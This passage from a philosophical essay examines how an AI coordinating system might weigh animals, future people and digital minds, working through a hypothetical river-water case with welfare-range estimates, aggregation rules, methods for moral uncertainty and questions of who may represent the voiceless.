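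Jeff McMahan's two-tier account, from *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), avoids ranking people. Below a threshold of mental capacity, how wrong it is to kill a being depends on the strength of its interest in staying alive, which is weaker if its mind has few links to its own future. Above the threshold, everyone deserves the same respect, so murdering an old man is as wrong as murdering a young one who would have lost more. But mental capacities vary by degrees, and McMahan has acknowledged that it is hard to explain why moral status should jump at one point on the scale and then stay level. Infants and some disabled adults also fall below any threshold high enough to exclude dogs. The account is mainly about killing, so a designer who accepted it would still have to decide how much weight to give other harms, such as the distress of a trout in warm water.

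In 1974 Robert Nozick considered a different division, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this position, nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit others, but people may sacrifice an animal whenever the benefits to other beings exceed its loss. The position does give animals weight, and Nozick insists in *Constraints and Animals* that they "count for something". But it would let researchers inflict extreme suffering on one dog to spare enough people a mild headache. Many people who accept some animal research would reject that, so they seem to believe that animals have some protection that greater total benefits to others can't override. Nozick also doubted that the position was adequate, even for animals.

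### How researchers estimate welfare ranges

A welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst that a kind of being can experience, so a species' range relative to the human one supplies a value for *r*. The best-known estimates come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, covered 11 farmed species. The researchers assumed hedonism and, like Singer, that equal amounts of welfare count equally. Nobody can measure how intense a salmon's pain is, so they looked for indirect evidence in several steps:

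1. They began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or compare its options.
2. They listed more than 100 traits that might vary with these functions. Parental care is one, and another is the ability to drop a habit that no longer brings a reward.
3. They searched the scientific literature for evidence that each species has each trait.
4. They combined the findings in several models and used random simulations to produce a spread of estimates.
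5. They adjusted the results for how fast each species may experience time. The evidence for this was how rapidly a light can flicker before the animal sees it as steady, and they gave only about a 40% chance that this roughly tracks the speed of experience.
6. They reduced the results to allow for the chance that the species feels nothing.

The table gives some of the results. The human range is 1, so a figure above 1 means the animal's best and worst experiences are further apart than a person's.

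| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The median for chickens compares the intensity of experiences at a given moment, not over a lifetime, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a person who lives for 80.

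Rethink Priorities illustrates the use of such figures with hens. Suppose a chicken's range is 10% of a person's, and that pleasure and pain are symmetrical. If hens in cages are halfway to the worst they can feel, and hens in a cage-free barn are a quarter of the way, moving one hen to the barn improves her life by a quarter of the negative half of her range. Over a year, this is worth 0.025 of a year of healthy human life, so forty hens would together gain as much as one person gains from an extra healthy year.

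Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders and suspects that salmon score lower than pigs largely because scientists have studied them less. It estimates a 65% chance that these vertebrates' ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range, assuming that the animals can feel and that hedonism is true. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer still stands by the general finding that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain.

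Dusel and Wieck report that Marc Fleurbaey, Christy Leppanen and Tatjana Višak criticize lists of traits for treating the same ability as equally important to every species. A solitary animal doesn't suffer from a lack of romance, and a list based on what matters to dogs might rate humans lower for their poor sense of smell. Fischer concedes that the traits may reflect the variety of an animal's feelings more than their intensity. This is a serious concession because, on his hedonist assumption, only intensity should affect the result.

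Other methods produce very different numbers. For chickens, Dusel and Wieck compare Fischer's median of 0.332 with estimates based on neuron counts. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears obtained 0.000003, 0.0017 or 0.017, depending on how they assumed welfare rises with the number of neurons. Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich counted only neurons in the cortex and obtained 0.0035. The highest of these figures is more than 100,000 times the lowest. Many critics consider neuron counts too crude, and researchers who use them mostly want to show that the calculation is possible. But no independent measurement of welfare exists, so researchers can't tell which method is closest.

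Višak rejects the search for differences altogether. *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of her book of that name, reports her view that a happy mouse can be as well off as a happy human. Part of her argument is that getting what one wants is equally good for any being, whatever it wants. On her view, *r* is 1 for any fish that has welfare at all. Her argument is more persuasive on a desire theory of welfare than on hedonism, because a hedonist can accept that a mouse may get everything it wants and still doubt that its joy is as intense as a person's.

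### The river case with the fish included

Here are the totals for the river, with the farmers, the town and the future residents at full weight and the fish at weight *w*.

| *w* | High draw | Medium draw | Low draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | 8 − 40*w* | 10 − 8*w* | 8 + 2*w* |
| 0.1 | 4 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | −4 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

Medium draw is the best option if *w* is below 0.2, and low draw is best if it is above. High draw is worse than medium draw at every weight, even zero, because of what it does to the future residents. The system therefore only needs to determine whether *w* is above or below 0.2.

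The published estimates don't settle whether low or medium draw is better. Salmon are the closest relatives of trout on Rethink Priorities' list. At their median estimate of 0.056, medium draw leads by 9.6 to 8.1, but at their 95th percentile of 0.513, low draw leads by 9.0 to 5.9. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical document, gives a mean of 0.451 for the probability that salmon are sentient. The estimates already include the chance that salmon feel nothing, so a system that multiplied them by this probability would count the same doubt twice.

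Moral status can also change the result. If *r* is 0.3, Singer would choose low draw. Someone who agreed with Kagan and set *s* at 0.5 would get a *w* of 0.15, and medium draw would win by 8.8 to 8.3. But if trout have lower status because their minds are simpler, and *r* is already low for the same reason, the designer has discounted the fish twice. Dusel and Wieck cite a warning about this from Jason Schukraft, who also worked on the Rethink Priorities project. A follower of Kagan would need to show that a simple mind makes a pain matter less as well as less intense.

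Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, plays down the practical importance of the dispute between equal status and hierarchy. That seems right for the river, where any pair of values with the same product *w* leads to the same choice. The dispute would matter more if a hospital had to choose between treating a dog's pain and an equally intense pain in a child.

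### Rules for combining interests

These totals all come from addition. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing a rule for combining interests is a moral decision, even when designers present it as a technical step. Addition ignores how well off each party already is, and many people think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

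Prioritarianism builds this in by giving extra weight to the worse off. One version adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare. Raising someone from 1 to 4 adds as much to the total as raising someone else from 16 to 25, although the second person gains three times as much. In the river case, if *w* is 0.1 but the system triples the weight of the fish because they are worse off than the people, this has the same effect as setting *w* at 0.3, and the system chooses low draw.

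The fish may not be worse off, though. If a trout's welfare range is small, a thriving trout has less welfare than a moderately contented person, so the rule would favour the trout. But a small range also limits how bad a life can be, so a trout in agony would be better off than a person in agony. The rule would then favour trout when everyone was doing well and people when everyone was suffering, which is surely the wrong way round for anyone who wants to relieve misery.

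The designer could avoid this by measuring each being against the best and worst that its own species can experience. A thriving trout would then score the same as a thriving person. Fleurbaey and Leppanen object that this method can make bad conditions look normal. Farmers have bred dairy cows for very high milk yields, which harms the cows' health. If researchers set the top of the scale by how well these cows can do, the cows will seem close to their best, and breeding healthier ones will look less urgent.

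Under a more extreme rule, the coordinator helps the worst off first and considers others only to break ties. In the river case, it again chooses low draw. But it would give up enormous benefits to everyone else to give the worst off the slightest relief.

Rights, by contrast, rule out some options before the system compares the rest. If the future residents have a right not to end up worse off at all, only low draw is allowed. If their right protects them only against severe harm, it might exclude high draw (−8) and allow medium (−1), and the system could then choose between medium and low by comparing totals. But rights can conflict. Seth Baum gives the example of one person who believes that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another who believes that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. The system can't satisfy both prohibitions if it treats them as absolute, and giving each a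 finite weight would misrepresent what these people believe.

The rules differ most when very many small interests compete with one large one. Suppose a system can spare either one person a day of agony or a billion insects a slight discomfort, and each insect's discomfort is a millionth as bad as the person's agony.

| Rule | Choice | Effect of the number of insects |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | The insects, whose discomfort adds up to 1,000 times the agony | Decisive |
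| Ten times as much weight for the person in agony | The insects, by 100 to 1 | Decisive once there are enough of them |
| Worst off first | The person | None |
| Rights | Either, unless helping one side violates a right | None where a right applies |

In the last row, a right against torture would forbid the system to *cause* the person's agony for the insects' sake, however many insects there were. It wouldn't settle whom to help if the person and the insects were already suffering. And if every insect had a right not to be killed, nobody could plough a field without violating it.

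### When numbers overwhelm everyone else

Adding up welfare creates a problem called swamping, in which one very numerous group determines every decision. In the river case, let *w* be 0.1, so that medium draw beats low draw 9.2 to 8.2. Now suppose high draw creates warm, slow water in which 100 million midge larvae each gain a ten-millionth of a unit. Their combined gain of 10 raises high draw from 4 to 14, so the larvae's welfare determines how much water the farmers take.

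Part of the trouble is that nobody knows whether midge larvae feel anything, or whether a typical larva's life is good or bad. If high draw made each larva's life slightly worse instead, high draw's total would fall to −6. The system multiplies the least reliable number in the calculation by 100 million, so that number would determine the result.

Animals may still outweigh humans in total even if each small animal gets a small weight. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) estimates that the background population of mammals, whose lives present choices can't affect, is about 6.6 billion billion. If each is weighted by the number of neurons in its cortex, an average non-human mammal counts for about 0.00035 of a present-day human, and the population is equivalent to about 2,300 trillion humans. Weighting by lifespan as well reduces this to 23 trillion, still roughly 200 times the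 number of humans ever born. The paper also notes that such weights would count some humans for less than others, since people differ in neurons and lifespan too.

Digital minds could raise the same problem within decades. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. His definition covers AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and it leaves open whether they feel anything. Counting them is also difficult, because one model on one cluster of chips might serve as virtual friends to a hundred people. Shiller would count a hundred minds in that case, since that is how many the users interact with.

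If AIs deserve standing, their numbers are no reason to withhold it. Baum compares excluding AIs because they would outvote everyone else to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. But granting AIs standing could give them control of every decision.

The comparison with Black South Africans is fair if the AIs have interests of their own, but weaker if they are copies that somebody made to win a vote. No party created Black South Africans as voters, and they did not vote on a maker's instructions. A voting system can account for this difference, for instance by giving all the copies of one AI a single vote between them. Adding up welfare allows no similar adjustment. If each copy can suffer, its suffering is real whoever made it, and a billion copies will dominate the sum.

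### Minds that gain more from each resource

Digital minds might also dominate without being numerous. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people do. A digital mind might run a thousand times faster than a brain, and so experience a thousand years in one year. It would need no food or housing, and its designers might make its pleasures stronger and longer-lasting than any humans evolved to feel. If a unit of electricity did 1,000 times as much good in such a mind as in a household, a system that maximised total welfare would cut off the household's electricity to power the mind.

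In 1974, Nozick imagined such a creature, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. His critics could dismiss it as fantasy then, but engineers might one day have commercial or moral reasons to build one. Rejecting hedonism doesn't remove the problem, because a mind might also have exceptionally strong desires, or more friendship and knowledge than any human could have.

A rule that helps the worst off first would give nothing to a blissful digital mind. But someone could exploit the rule by building a mind that suffers more than anyone else and demanding resources to relieve it. Any rule that takes welfare into account gives some advantage to whoever can design the beings whose welfare counts.

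### Caps, group weights and limits on copying

Designers could cap how much any one kind of being can change the total. If midges can contribute no more than 5 in either direction, high draw scores 9 and medium draw wins with 9.2. But the system then ignores any harm beyond the cap. Once a plan has harmed enough midges to reach −5, harming ten times as many doesn't lower its score further, and a company whose digital minds had reached their cap could torment a million more of them without changing the total.

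Giving each group a fixed weight is another way to limit the influence of numbers. Suppose trout and midges get equal shares, and the river holds 10,000 trout and 100 million midges. One trout then counts as much as 10,000 midges. If a chemical spill killed nine-tenths of the midges, each survivor would count ten times as much as before. The result also depends on who defines the groups. Baum points to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw voting districts to favour their own party. A biologist who split the midges into 50 species could similarly win them 50 shares.

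Limits on copying could keep digital minds from becoming too numerous, but they would not address the number of insects. Baum reports that Roman Yampolskiy would go further and build no AI that merits standing. Baum replies that such AIs may be among the most capable, so people could lose a great deal by not having them. Limits on copying also need enforcement. If someone breaks them, excluding the illegal copies' interests would punish the copies for what their maker did.

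Shulman and Bostrom suggest there may be less conflict over resources than these remedies assume. If AI makes the world vastly richer, super-beneficiaries could receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total welfare would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and people might still live far better than they do now. A designer could secure this by guaranteeing each existing group a minimum before adding up the rest. The guarantee takes little from the others if resources grow enough, but the river's water is limited, and the farmers could not irrigate with a ten-thousandth of it.

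## Deciding while unsure who counts

A coordinating system may have to choose a water plan before anyone knows whether trout can feel pain. Its designer may also be unsure whether feeling pain is enough to make a trout count. Baum and Slavkovik call these descriptive and moral uncertainty. Biologists can reduce the descriptive uncertainty by studying trout. But no study of trout would persuade a strict follower of Kant, who thinks only rational beings count, so moral uncertainty needs separate treatment.

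### Whether a trout can feel

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three rules for dealing with a being that may be sentient. An "incautionary" principle lets people treat it as if it were not sentient. A precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient. An expected value principle multiplies the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo finds the incautionary principle the least plausible.

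It can also have terrible results. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, describes Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and did not respond to anyone for about five months. Her clinicians presumed she was unconscious. Once she could communicate through a keyboard, she reported that having her airway suctioned had terrified her, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

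A cautious coordinator could include every being whose chance of sentience is above some threshold. Sebo (2025), in *The moral circle*, sets the threshold low, at any non-negligible chance of mattering morally. Moret, whose proposal uses a similar test, argues that some chance of harm is worse than none if all else is equal. In the river case all else is not equal, because sparing the trout leaves less water for the farmers. Moret's argument is a good reason not to ignore the trout, but it doesn't establish how much they should count.

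Suppose each unit of fish welfare is worth 0.3 of a human unit if trout can feel. If the system gives this full weight to any animal whose chance of feeling is above the threshold, low draw wins by 8.6 to 7.6, whether the chance for trout is 2% or 98%. If trout fall just below the threshold, medium draw wins by 10 to 8, so a tiny change in the estimated chance could decide how much water the farmers get.

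Weighting by probability avoids this jump. The system multiplies 0.3 by the chance that trout can feel.

| Chance that trout can feel | Effective weight | High draw | Medium draw | Low draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 0.24 | −1.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −4.0 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

Low draw is better than medium only if the chance that trout can feel is more than two-thirds. Compared with medium, it loses 2 units if trout feel nothing and gains 1 if they can feel.

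A system that managed a thousand rivers would be wrong about trout in all of them or in none, because every decision would depend on the same fact. This weakens a common defence of expected value, which is that good and bad luck even out over many decisions. Someone who wants to avoid a very large mistake could reasonably give the trout more than their probability-weighted share.

The method also needs a probability of sentience, and good estimates are scarce. Applying Rethink Priorities' mean estimate of 0.451 for salmon to trout would give trout an effective weight of about 0.14, so the method would select medium draw. Birch thinks there is strong evidence that fish are sentient and a realistic possibility that adult insects are, but he gives no percentage for either.

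Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The median chance that such a system would exist was 4.5% by 2025, 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. They also cite a larger, more representative survey of AI researchers, whose median respondent also chose 2050 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%. These forecasts give the chance that at least one such system exists anywhere, so a designer can't use them as the probability that a particular chatbot feels anything.

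### Precautions without a probability

Birch thinks policy shouldn't wait for people to agree on the probability that a being is sentient. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people design precautions. Experts decide which beings qualify. Birch's own list includes all adult vertebrates, adult insects, octopuses and crabs. He calls a being an "investigation priority" if the evidence is too thin but more research might change that, and he puts insect larvae in this group.

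In the river case, the trout would qualify but the midge larvae would not, so the larvae's welfare could no longer decide the farmers' water supply merely because there are 100 million of them. But if larvae do feel, the system would ignore their suffering until somebody studies it.

Once a being is a candidate, Birch thinks people must consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. He wants citizens to judge this because experts, though they know more about trout, have no special authority over how to weigh a trout's suffering against a farmer's income. His model is a panel of at least 150 people, chosen at random to resemble the population, who hear evidence together and then deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. Birch once feared that such panels would just repeat the experts' opinions. He changed his mind after taking part in public discussions of genome editing, where people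 deferred to the experts on the science but often disagreed with them about values.

The panel would put each proposed precaution through four tests. If the proposal were to limit the farmers to medium draw, the panel would ask:

1. Is it permissible in principle? The limit must not violate basic rights or depart too far from the public's moral values.
2. Is it adequate? It must reduce the risk to the trout to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can.
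3. Is it reasonably necessary? Low draw would cost the farmers another 5 units, so the panel should prefer it only if medium draw leaves too much risk.
4. Is it consistent? If the valley lets anglers hook trout for sport, the panel must explain why farmers should give up crops to spare them.

Elected representatives would then decide whether to adopt the recommendation. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people outside such a panel have not heard its evidence, so they have no good reason to defer to it. Birch accepts this for drastic measures, such as a law requiring everyone to be vegan, but thinks panels can settle narrower questions about precautions that most people already accept in principle.

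Lakhany argues that Birch's framework can't both stay neutral between theories of consciousness and guide action. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, as a position that reasonable people can hold. Yet he excludes plants because a certain kind of evidence is missing, and biopsychists consider that kind of evidence irrelevant. Birch answers that biopsychists can accept his list for practical purposes if they admit that their view is speculative. Many would not admit that, so Lakhany seems right that the framework takes sides. But a rule that excluded nothing would be useless, and Birch at least makes his reasons for exclusion public.

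A system that settles thousands of small disputes a day could not call a panel for each, but a panel could set general rules in advance, such as a minimum summer flow. Birch holds that only real conversations protect the public from having experts' values imposed on it, which counts against having language models play the 150 citizens. He would let a decision-maker who lacks the time or money for a panel imagine what one would say, but he calls this a poor substitute.

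### Following the likeliest theory, or taking a vote

Now suppose the designer knows that trout can feel but is still unsure which theory of moral standing is right. She divides her credence, or degree of belief, among three theories.

| Theory | Credence | High draw | Medium draw | Low draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 40% | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| Future people count too | 35% | 8 | 10 | 8 |
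| Fish count as well, at a weight of 0.3 | 25% | −4 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Expected value | | 8.2 | 9.8 | 7.35 |

She could follow the theory she thinks most likely, which leads to high draw. This is easy, but the result depends on how she divides up the theories. If she split the view that only present people count into two versions with a credence of 20% each, the theory that includes future people would become the most likely, and medium draw would win. Newberry and Ord (2021) give a more extreme example in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Since each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, this person would have to act as an egoist.

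Another option is to compare the plans in pairs and give each theory a vote weighted by its credence. Medium draw beats high by 60% to 40%, because both theories that include future people rank it higher. It beats low by 75% to 25%. Splitting a theory into versions that rank the plans the same way makes no difference, because their votes add up to the same share. But voting can produce the kind of cycle described earlier with three voters. It also ignores the size of the stakes, so two theories with equal credence count equally, even if a plan is slightly inconvenient on one and an atrocity on the other.

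### Expected value across theories

Taking the expected value accounts for how much is at stake under each theory. The designer multiplies each theory's figure for a plan by her credence in that theory, then adds the results. Medium draw has the highest total, 9.8, as the last row of the table shows.

She can include doubt about the facts in the same sum. If there is only a 50% chance that trout can feel, the fish theory's figures become 2, 8.8 and 8.3. Medium draw then leads high by only 10.1 to 9.7, because the trout count only if the fish theory is right and they can feel.

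This calculation assumes that the three theories share a unit. That seems natural here, because the farmers' gains are the same size under all three, and the theories differ only in whose gains count. But someone who believes that only living people count might also believe that each living person matters more than the other theories imply. If the designer doubles the first row of the original table to reflect this, high draw wins by 14.6 to 14.2. When the theory is applied alone, the doubled figures lead to the same choices as the originals, so the designer can't tell from those choices which set is correct. The problem is worse for theories that don't use numbers. Newberry and Ord point out that there is no obvious way to compare an absolute ban on eating pork with a utilitarian's estimate of the harm in eating something else.

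Expected value also gives great influence to any theory on which the stakes are very large. With ten times as many fish in the river, the fish theory's figures become −112, −14 and 14, and the expected values are −18.8, 4.4 and 8.7. Low draw now has the highest expected value, although the designer's credence in the fish theory is still only 25%. With a thousand times as many fish, a credence of about 0.12% would be enough to put low draw first.

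Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, though some of it is a reasonable response to scale. If fish count, harming ten times as many is much worse, and a method that ignored the difference would be defective. But a theory can also have huge stakes because it makes an extravagant moral claim. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Almost nobody believes this, but a system that gave it a tiny credence might have to stop all farming in the valley.

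One remedy, proposed by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is to rescale each theory's figures so that they have equal variance, a standard measure of spread, across the available plans. Medium draw then wins in the river case, but it also wins with ten times or a million times as many fish. The remedy therefore prevents fanaticism, but it also prevents a reasonable response to the number of fish. Adding a fourth plan that nobody would choose can also change the variance, and with it the ranking of the other three.

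### A parliament of theories

Another approach is the imaginary parliament mentioned earlier in connection with coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom (2009), who developed it with Toby Ord, called it a kind of metaphor. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the designer's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. The theories don't need a common unit, because each delegate compares plans by the standards of only one theory.

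Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, with each plan's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the plan with the most votes actually wins. The imaginary lottery gives even a large group a reason to bargain with a small one, since every vote affects the odds.

Without any deals, 100 delegates would cast 40 votes for high draw, 35 for medium and 25 for low. The fish theory's delegates consider high draw very bad and medium nearly as good as low. They could offer to switch all 25 of their votes to medium if ten delegates for the theory that counts only present people do the same. Medium draw would then win by 70 votes to 30. Under the imaginary lottery, the deal would raise the expected result from 3.2 to 4.1 by the fish theory's standards, and from 11.75 to 12.5 by the present-people theory's standards. The same deal would still benefit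 both sides if there were ten times as many fish, since higher stakes don't bring a theory more delegates.

That protects the parliament from fanaticism, but it also limits what the fish theory's delegates can achieve when a decision matters enormously by their standards. They would do better if they could trade across decisions, giving way on something minor, such as lighting along the riverbank, in return for support on the water. If the system settles every matter separately, it may make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this and note that the solution, settling everything at once, is far too complicated.

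They also admit that the parliament can cycle and that nobody has fully specified its rules. Thomas Cederborg's objection to the lottery in coherent extrapolated volition also applies here, if the designer gives any credence to a theory on which suffering is good. Delegates for that theory could extract concessions by threatening to vote for something horrible, because the other delegates negotiate as if the lottery were real, even though it is only imaginary.

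Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the parliament is so underspecified that its behavior is largely unclear. They replace the informal description of delegates with bargaining theory. Under Nash's rule, for example, the moral theories can be the parties to a bargain, again without a common unit for comparing them.

As with farmers and fish, much depends on what happens if there is no deal. Suppose the present arrangement would then continue, which scores zero on every theory. High draw scores below zero on the fish theory, so the rule excludes it. The product of the three theories' gains is 836 for medium draw and about 413 for low, so medium wins. But with ten times as many fish, medium draw also scores below zero on the fish theory. Only low draw is then an improvement on every theory, so the rule would select it even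 if the designer's credence in the fish theory were 1%, which gives an unlikely theory a veto.

The designer could remove the veto by using the parliament's lottery as the disagreement point. But under the theory that counts only present people, the lottery is worth 11.75 and medium draw only 11, so no single plan improves on the lottery for every theory. Only a different lottery or a package of several decisions could do that.

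Bargaining also can't account for the stakes when there are only two options. If one theory favours high draw and another favours low draw, any choice that is better by one theory is worse by the other, so there is nothing to trade. Without a common unit for comparing stakes, the designer's credences alone decide the outcome, even if one theory has far more at stake.

With the original numbers, every method except following the most likely theory can lead to medium draw. The choice of method matters most when one theory implies enormous stakes. No method handles that case well, but expected value at least takes the number of fish into account. A designer can restrain it by leaving out theories that have almost nothing in their favour, but must then judge which theories to take seriously, much as anyone using Birch's list must judge which animals to take seriously.

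### Decisions that can be undone

A designer who may be wrong about who counts has a reason to prefer plans that people can later change. Yudkowsky worries about an extreme case, in which designers build a moral error permanently into a superintelligence. Birch wants panels to revisit their decisions regularly and whenever important new evidence appears. He also recommends that doctors wait for a brain-injured patient's condition to stabilise before deciding whether to withdraw life support, provided a humane way to hasten death would still be available later.

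The valley could start with medium draw, let biologists study the trout for a few years, and then increase or reduce pumping. This would help most with doubt about the facts. No experiment can show whether sentience is enough for moral standing, and moral opinion may take generations to change.

Whether a plan is reversible also depends on who counts. If heavy pumping kills the trout, the valley can pump less and restock the river. A follower of Leopold, who cares about the river's ecological community, might consider most of the damage repaired, but Regan, who cares about each animal, would consider none of it repaired, because restocking does nothing for the trout that died.

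Even a reversible plan may last because nobody with power wants to change it. Farmers who are allowed to pump a lot of water will plant crops that need more of it, borrow against the harvest, and fight any later cut. If they are allowed a moderate amount and it turns out that trout feel nothing, they will soon ask for more. The trout can't object if the limit is too high, so it is safer to start with less pumping than the estimates support and make the farmers argue for an increase.

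The cautious choice with digital minds is not to create them yet. A company that waits this year can still create one next year, but once it has made a mind that can suffer, deleting it may be a further wrong. Caviola and Saad's respondents leaned slightly towards seeing a moratorium until 2040 as good. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that the first digital minds would then arrive when more was at stake.

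Waiting can also do harm. A finding that trout feel no pain comes too late for a farmer who went bankrupt during the five-year study. If the river is already too warm in August, trout may suffer every summer until the study ends. Birch adopts the philosopher Daniel Steel's principle that scientific uncertainty should never paralyse policy, and he rejects leaving these questions open indefinitely.

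School closures during the COVID-19 pandemic show how hard this can be. Closing schools protected people who were vulnerable to the virus but set back children's learning and put some at greater risk of abuse, so critics could use the precautionary principle to argue for keeping them open. Britain kept schools open during its November 2020 lockdown and closed them in January 2021, when a new variant was spreading. Birch advises looking for a response that deals with both risks, and judging which is worse only if there isn't one. In the valley, the farmers might be able to store winter rain and leave the river alone in August. If they have nowhere to store it, any further delay will harm either the farmers or the trout.

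## Who may speak for them, and with what power

Whenever the farmers ask for more water, somebody has to argue the trout's case. The trout can't choose that person or dismiss them for doing it badly, and neither can the people who will live in the valley in 75 years.

### Representatives nobody chose

Civil law already deals with "the absent", people who have left home and cannot be traced (Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati, 2023). If a missing person owns a shop that has to stay open, someone must be able to act in the owner's name. *Representing the Absent* extends the idea to past and future generations. But a missing owner may return and sue a dishonest manager, while an animal can never itself sue the person who represents it.

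Elections combine two kinds of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated in 1967, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains. In formal representation, people authorise a representative and can hold that person to account, for example by voting them out. In substantive representation, the representative acts in the interests of the people represented. A politician who wins fairly and then ignores the voters represents them only formally. A passer-by who calls a vet for an injured dog acts in the dog's interests, although the dog never authorised it.

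Pitkin also described representation by resemblance and by symbol. Trout can't be represented by resemblance, because no trout can sit on a water board. A symbolic representative needs the acceptance of those it stands for, and only the people at the bushfire workshop, not koalas, could accept or reject the AI koala. The remaining option is to act in the trout's interests, which someone can do well or badly whether or not the trout know about it. Andrew Rehfeld's theory is that a person becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one. If a court lets a biologist speak for the trout, she represents them, even if she does it badly.

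Trout cannot punish a bad representative, but people can try to choose a good one for them. Jane Mansbridge contrasts a "sanctions model", in which voters monitor a representative and punish misconduct, with a "selection model", in which they pick someone who already wants what they want. The selection model suits trout better, but the choice still depends on a theory of who counts. For example, a biologist who has spent her life protecting rivers may care about the species' survival but very little about what each fish feels.

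Mansbridge still expects representatives to explain themselves. The trout can't question an explanation as voters can, so their representative can only publish her reasons for other people to judge.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to restrain international bodies that nobody elected. These include superiors dismissing officials, funders withholding money, courts imposing penalties, and similar organisations checking each other's work. All seven could restrain a guardian for the trout, but living people would have to use them, and some of those people want the water. If the farmers' association paid the guardian's salary, its power to withhold the money would make her serve the farmers. She needs supervisors with no stake in the river, who may be hard to find in a small valley.

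### Everyone affected

The usual argument for giving outsiders a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to the Codex of Justinian and credit Robert Dahl with its modern form. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it could entitle people to vote in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American ones.

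Robert Goodin accepts that kind of result and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The word "might" matters because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. High draw would devastate the fish and low draw would help them slightly, so a rule that admitted only those actually affected would have to wait for the outcome. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of determining who belongs to a decision-making group. It also questions why participation rights should be equal if they rest on interests, since some people have far more at stake than others.

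The word "affected" can include trout and people not yet born. Dahl wrote of a right to participate, which a trout couldn't use. But Fung and Gray also discuss a weaker form of influence that can benefit a trout, in which decision-makers must review the effects on everyone concerned.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that the all-affected principle doesn't require including distant generations, because people alive now cannot affect them. The argument resembles the non-identity problem. It is weaker if the system counts the interests of whoever will live in the valley, as Kumar's approach suggests, and it gives no reason to exclude the trout that are already alive.

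In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) accepts that a representative can sometimes be legitimate without authorisation, but denies that present decisions govern future people. Beckman thinks that governing people requires actual authority over them, which the living will probably never have over the unborn. A factory's smoke may burden a village across the border, but the villagers don't have to obey the factory. Similarly, heavy pumping might leave Ana with a ruined river, but her generation could still change the rules.

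Democracy also gives people power over the constitution itself. A proxy could vote on a water plan for Ana, but the unborn cannot create or amend the rules under which the proxy votes. Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, therefore concludes that full democratic legitimacy between generations is impossible, and that justice should guide people instead. Ana would still have a claim to a decent river. The farmers would owe it to her as a matter of justice, as they owe a neighbour clean air, rather than because she is a fellow citizen without a vote.

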